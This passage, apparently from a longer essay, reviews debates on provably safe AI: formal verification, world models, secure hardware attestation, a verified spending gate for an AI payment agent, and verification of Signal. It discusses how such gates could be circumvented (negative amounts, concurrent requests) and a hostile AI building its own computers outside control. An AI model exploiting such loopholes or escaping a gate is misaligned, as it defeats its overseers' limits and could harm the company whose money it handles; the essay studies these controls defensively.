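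Probabilities answer the objection for random failures but not for deliberate attacks, because ε is hard to find when someone is trying to cause a failure. Engineers can estimate how often a model is wrong in normal use, but an attacker will look for the cases where it is wrong, and there the probability of error may be close to 1. An AI system that searches for the plan with the best predicted outcome may end up in the same cases even when nobody is attacking it. Dickson adds that for a DNA synthesiser even a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen would be far too high.

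Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This doesn't follow, because an attacker only has to predict the results of one plan that works, while a verifier needs a model that is right about every plan the verifier approves.

### The record on simpler systems

Dickson also argues that if it were practical to prove that a drone can't hurt anyone, somebody would probably have done it already, because such a proof would be worth a great deal of money. Companies have spent heavily on self-driving cars, and none of those cars comes with a proof that it won't crash.

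A hardware engineer gave another example in the comments. Computer chips should be much easier to verify than cars, because designers build them to behave like simple logic. But one team's verification tool took seven and a half hours to prove that a circuit divides numbers correctly, even after the team split the problem into parts. Designers verify small parts of a chip this way and rely on simulations and random tests for the whole.

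Omohundro blamed the method, which was mostly brute-force search. Designers already have reasons for believing that a chip works, and an AI prover could turn those reasons into a proof, one part at a time. In Tegmark and Omohundro's example, finding a proof that depends on 40 yes-or-no choices means searching about 1.1 trillion combinations. Splitting it into two independent proofs with 20 choices each reduces that to about 2 million.

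Omohundro also argued that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, as seL4's developers did, and cited experts who expected that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as a mathematician with a PhD. Dickson agreed that AI would help find proofs, but thought it wouldn't help much with modelling until superintelligence arrived, which would be too late.

For software and chips, Omohundro has turned out to be right. By late 2026, AI agents had written proofs about a whole kernel, helped verify a multicore processor, and helped build and correct the models those proofs relied on. But people had designed all these systems and written manuals for them. The human body has no manual and can't be redesigned to make the proof easier, so these results do little to answer Dickson's objection about viruses.

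Bridges are an intermediate case. Omohundro suggested writing engineers' design rules in Lean, so that an AI system could prove that a new bridge follows them. A commenter replied that the rules assume a designer who wants the bridge to stand, and that a malicious designer could probably follow them all and still design a bridge that falls down. Omohundro agreed that today's rules would not be enough against powerful AI systems.

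### Matching the proof to the machine

Dalrymple and colleagues hope that anyone will be able to check a safety proof without trusting the people who made it. They compare this to nuclear treaties, which countries signed partly because each could verify what the others were doing. Dickson's last objection is that checking a proof doesn't show that it applies to the machine in front of you. A DNA synthesiser might contain a hidden switch that the proof doesn't cover. A chatbot's customers can't see the computer it runs on, so a company could publish a proof about one system and run another.

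Omohundro's answer is secure hardware. A chip can hold a secret key and use it to sign a statement about which program it is running, and a customer can check the signature from anywhere. Sensors erase the key if someone opens the chip.

This means a customer has to trust fewer things, but they still include the manufacturer and the sensors. Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof that a device detects every physically possible attack, but list this among the problems still to solve. Ammann's plan also treats it as an open question how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system in use. Dickson is right that some physical inspection will remain necessary, at least where the chips are made.

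### Proofs about the weights

How serious these objections are depends on whether the proof is about a model's weights, the actions that a verified gate lets through, or the ordinary software around the model.

Hatfield-Dodds considers it hopeless to verify a language model's weights. Even a small model has a few billion of them, far more than verifiers can handle, and he calls a proof irrelevant if it ignores the computer's rounding. The 2026 verification competition supports his point about size, but his point about rounding is too strong, since rounding rarely matters for ordinary networks.

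Tegmark and Omohundro mostly agree about the weights, which is why they want to replace networks with code. They argue that networks are good at learning but have no special advantage afterwards. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automatic tool worked out the network's algorithm and wrote it in Python, and a verification tool then proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly.

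Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition has a simple algorithm and an exact specification, but translating a novel or recognising a face has neither. Hatfield-Dodds expects ordinary code to remain worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so companies would keep using networks for them. The compact proofs in the previous section also suggest that much of what a network does may have no short description. Hatfield-Dodds has the stronger argument until someone converts a large network without losing much of its ability.

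Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that AI companies could avoid the danger by building only verified tools instead of general systems that act by themselves. Someone could turn a tool into an agent with a short loop that repeatedly queries it for the best action, in the form of commands for a robot, and runs those commands.

### A gate for payments

A verified gate avoids the weights by checking each action. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers up to a total of $1,000. The agent has no access to the bank and can only send requests to this program, which deals in whole dollars:

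```
spent = 0

pay(amount, supplier):
    if amount > 0 and amount <= 1000 - spent:
        spent = spent + amount
        send_to_bank(amount, supplier)
    else:
        refuse
```

The property to prove is that the program never sends more than $1,000 in total. The invariant is that the total sent so far is at most `spent`, and that `spent` is between 0 and 1,000:

1. At the start, both numbers are 0.
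2. If the program refuses a request, neither number changes.
3. If it accepts one, `amount` is at most `1000 - spent`, so `spent` rises to at most 1,000. The total sent rises by the same amount, so it is still at most `spent`.

Without the first half of the check, a request for −500 would lower `spent` to −500, and the agent could then send $1,500.

The proof does not depend on which requests the agent makes, so the limit holds even if the agent is confused, a criminal has tricked it, or it is far more intelligent than the people who wrote the gate. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for world models, this is close to the highest level, where a property holds in every possible world.

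The proof still makes some assumptions about the surrounding system:

- The gate handles one request at a time. Otherwise two requests for $600 could both pass the check while `spent` was still 0.
- The gate remembers `spent` when it restarts.
- The bank carries out each transfer only once.
- The agent has no other way to pay anyone, which is the kind of isolation that seL4 provides.

These are ordinary engineering problems, and the ones about the company's own software could have proofs of their own.

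The agent could still pay a fake invoice for $900. The company can add a list of approved suppliers, or require every payment to match an order and a delivery record, and prove that the gate enforces these rules. But the records might be false, or the agent might have ordered something it shouldn't have. A gate that refused every payment would satisfy the spending limit, but refusing to pay can also do damage, for example if the company's insurance lapses.

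A requirement that the agent causes no harm cannot yet replace all these rules, because nobody can state it in a form that the gate could check. Defining it as "no payment leaves anyone worse off" would forbid most purchases, since a rival supplier loses a sale. Ammann's plan mentions a more promising form, an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. That still requires a definition of a harmful outcome and a model of what suppliers do with the money. If the model allows suppliers to do anything, every payment might lead to harm, and the gate would approve none. If it gives probabilities instead, somebody has to justify them.

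A commenter on Dickson's essay described the same difficulty for software. One can prove that a program resists attack, because the proof only has to cover that program. But the program might send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database elsewhere on the internet. Ruling that out would require a specification that covers every system the program might affect.

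Hatfield-Dodds objects that world models only move the problem, since someone then has to show that the model matches reality. On this view, the time would be better spent listing possible threats and deciding what to do about them. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Their reply works for the spending limit, where the proof depends on a short list of assumptions that engineers can check. For harm in general, Hatfield-Dodds is right, because building the world model would be most of the work and a proof would add little until it was built.

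A gate also controls only the actions that pass through it. A commenter suggested that a hostile AI system could secretly build its own computers. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem, and said that his long-term designs require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure. Nobody could prove mathematically that every country and company had joined.

### Signal Shot and the software around the model

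In the same discussion, Omohundro described the narrower aim of protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI systems, rather than proving that the systems behave well. The 2023 paper had listed some easier problems of this kind, including secure logins, blockchains and encrypted messaging. Tegmark and Omohundro thought it would be quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

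That specification may be easy to write, but it can be too weak. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A launch system could have satisfied their specification even if a stranger could guess the code.

Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation now backs Signal Shot, a project on encrypted messaging. Lean FRO describes it as a joint effort with Signal to verify both the Signal protocol and the Rust code that implements it. In *Why Lean?*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains that the team will use Aeneas, the tool from Microsoft's SymCrypt project, to translate the Rust code into Lean, where AI can help prove it correct. De Moura thinks the remaining obstacle is the software platform, not AI's ability.

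*Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) sets out the stages of verifying Signal. One group proves security properties of the abstract protocol against a defined attacker, while another proves that individual functions in the code are correct. The groups then have to connect their proofs, because a secure protocol and correct functions don't by themselves make a secure program. Later stages cover how Signal manages conversations and how its protocols work together.

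One of the functions handles numbers too large for a single 64-bit value, so it stores each number in five parts. Signal's cryptography uses only the remainder after dividing by a particular prime number, so the specification requires the result to have the same remainder as the input. It also requires each of the five parts to stay below a limit. The code is optimised for speed, which makes it hard to tell from reading it that it meets the specification. People write the specification and AI agents can write the proof, but people still review the proof to make sure it is readable and easy to maintain.

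In November 2026, seven months after Tegmark presented this plan, Google DeepMind announced its proofs about Signal's compiled code. Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026) quotes a report that the researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they examined. DeepMind's work overlaps with Signal Shot but doesn't replace it. According to VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the proofs cover conversations between two people, but not group chats, the phone apps or side channels. In 2025 Bhargavan described verification of Signal's full codebase as "still some distance away", and much of it remains unverified even after DeepMind's proofs.

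Ordinary software has by far the best prospects of the three targets, because specifications often exist and AI provers can already do much of the proving. Verifying it also matters for AI safety, since the same methods could help protect a model's weights from theft or stop an agent from tampering with its payment gate. Hatfield-Dodds supports this kind of verification but doesn't consider it a substitute for research on the AI systems themselves. A fully verified Signal, for example, would still encrypt and deliver a fraudulent message written by an AI system.
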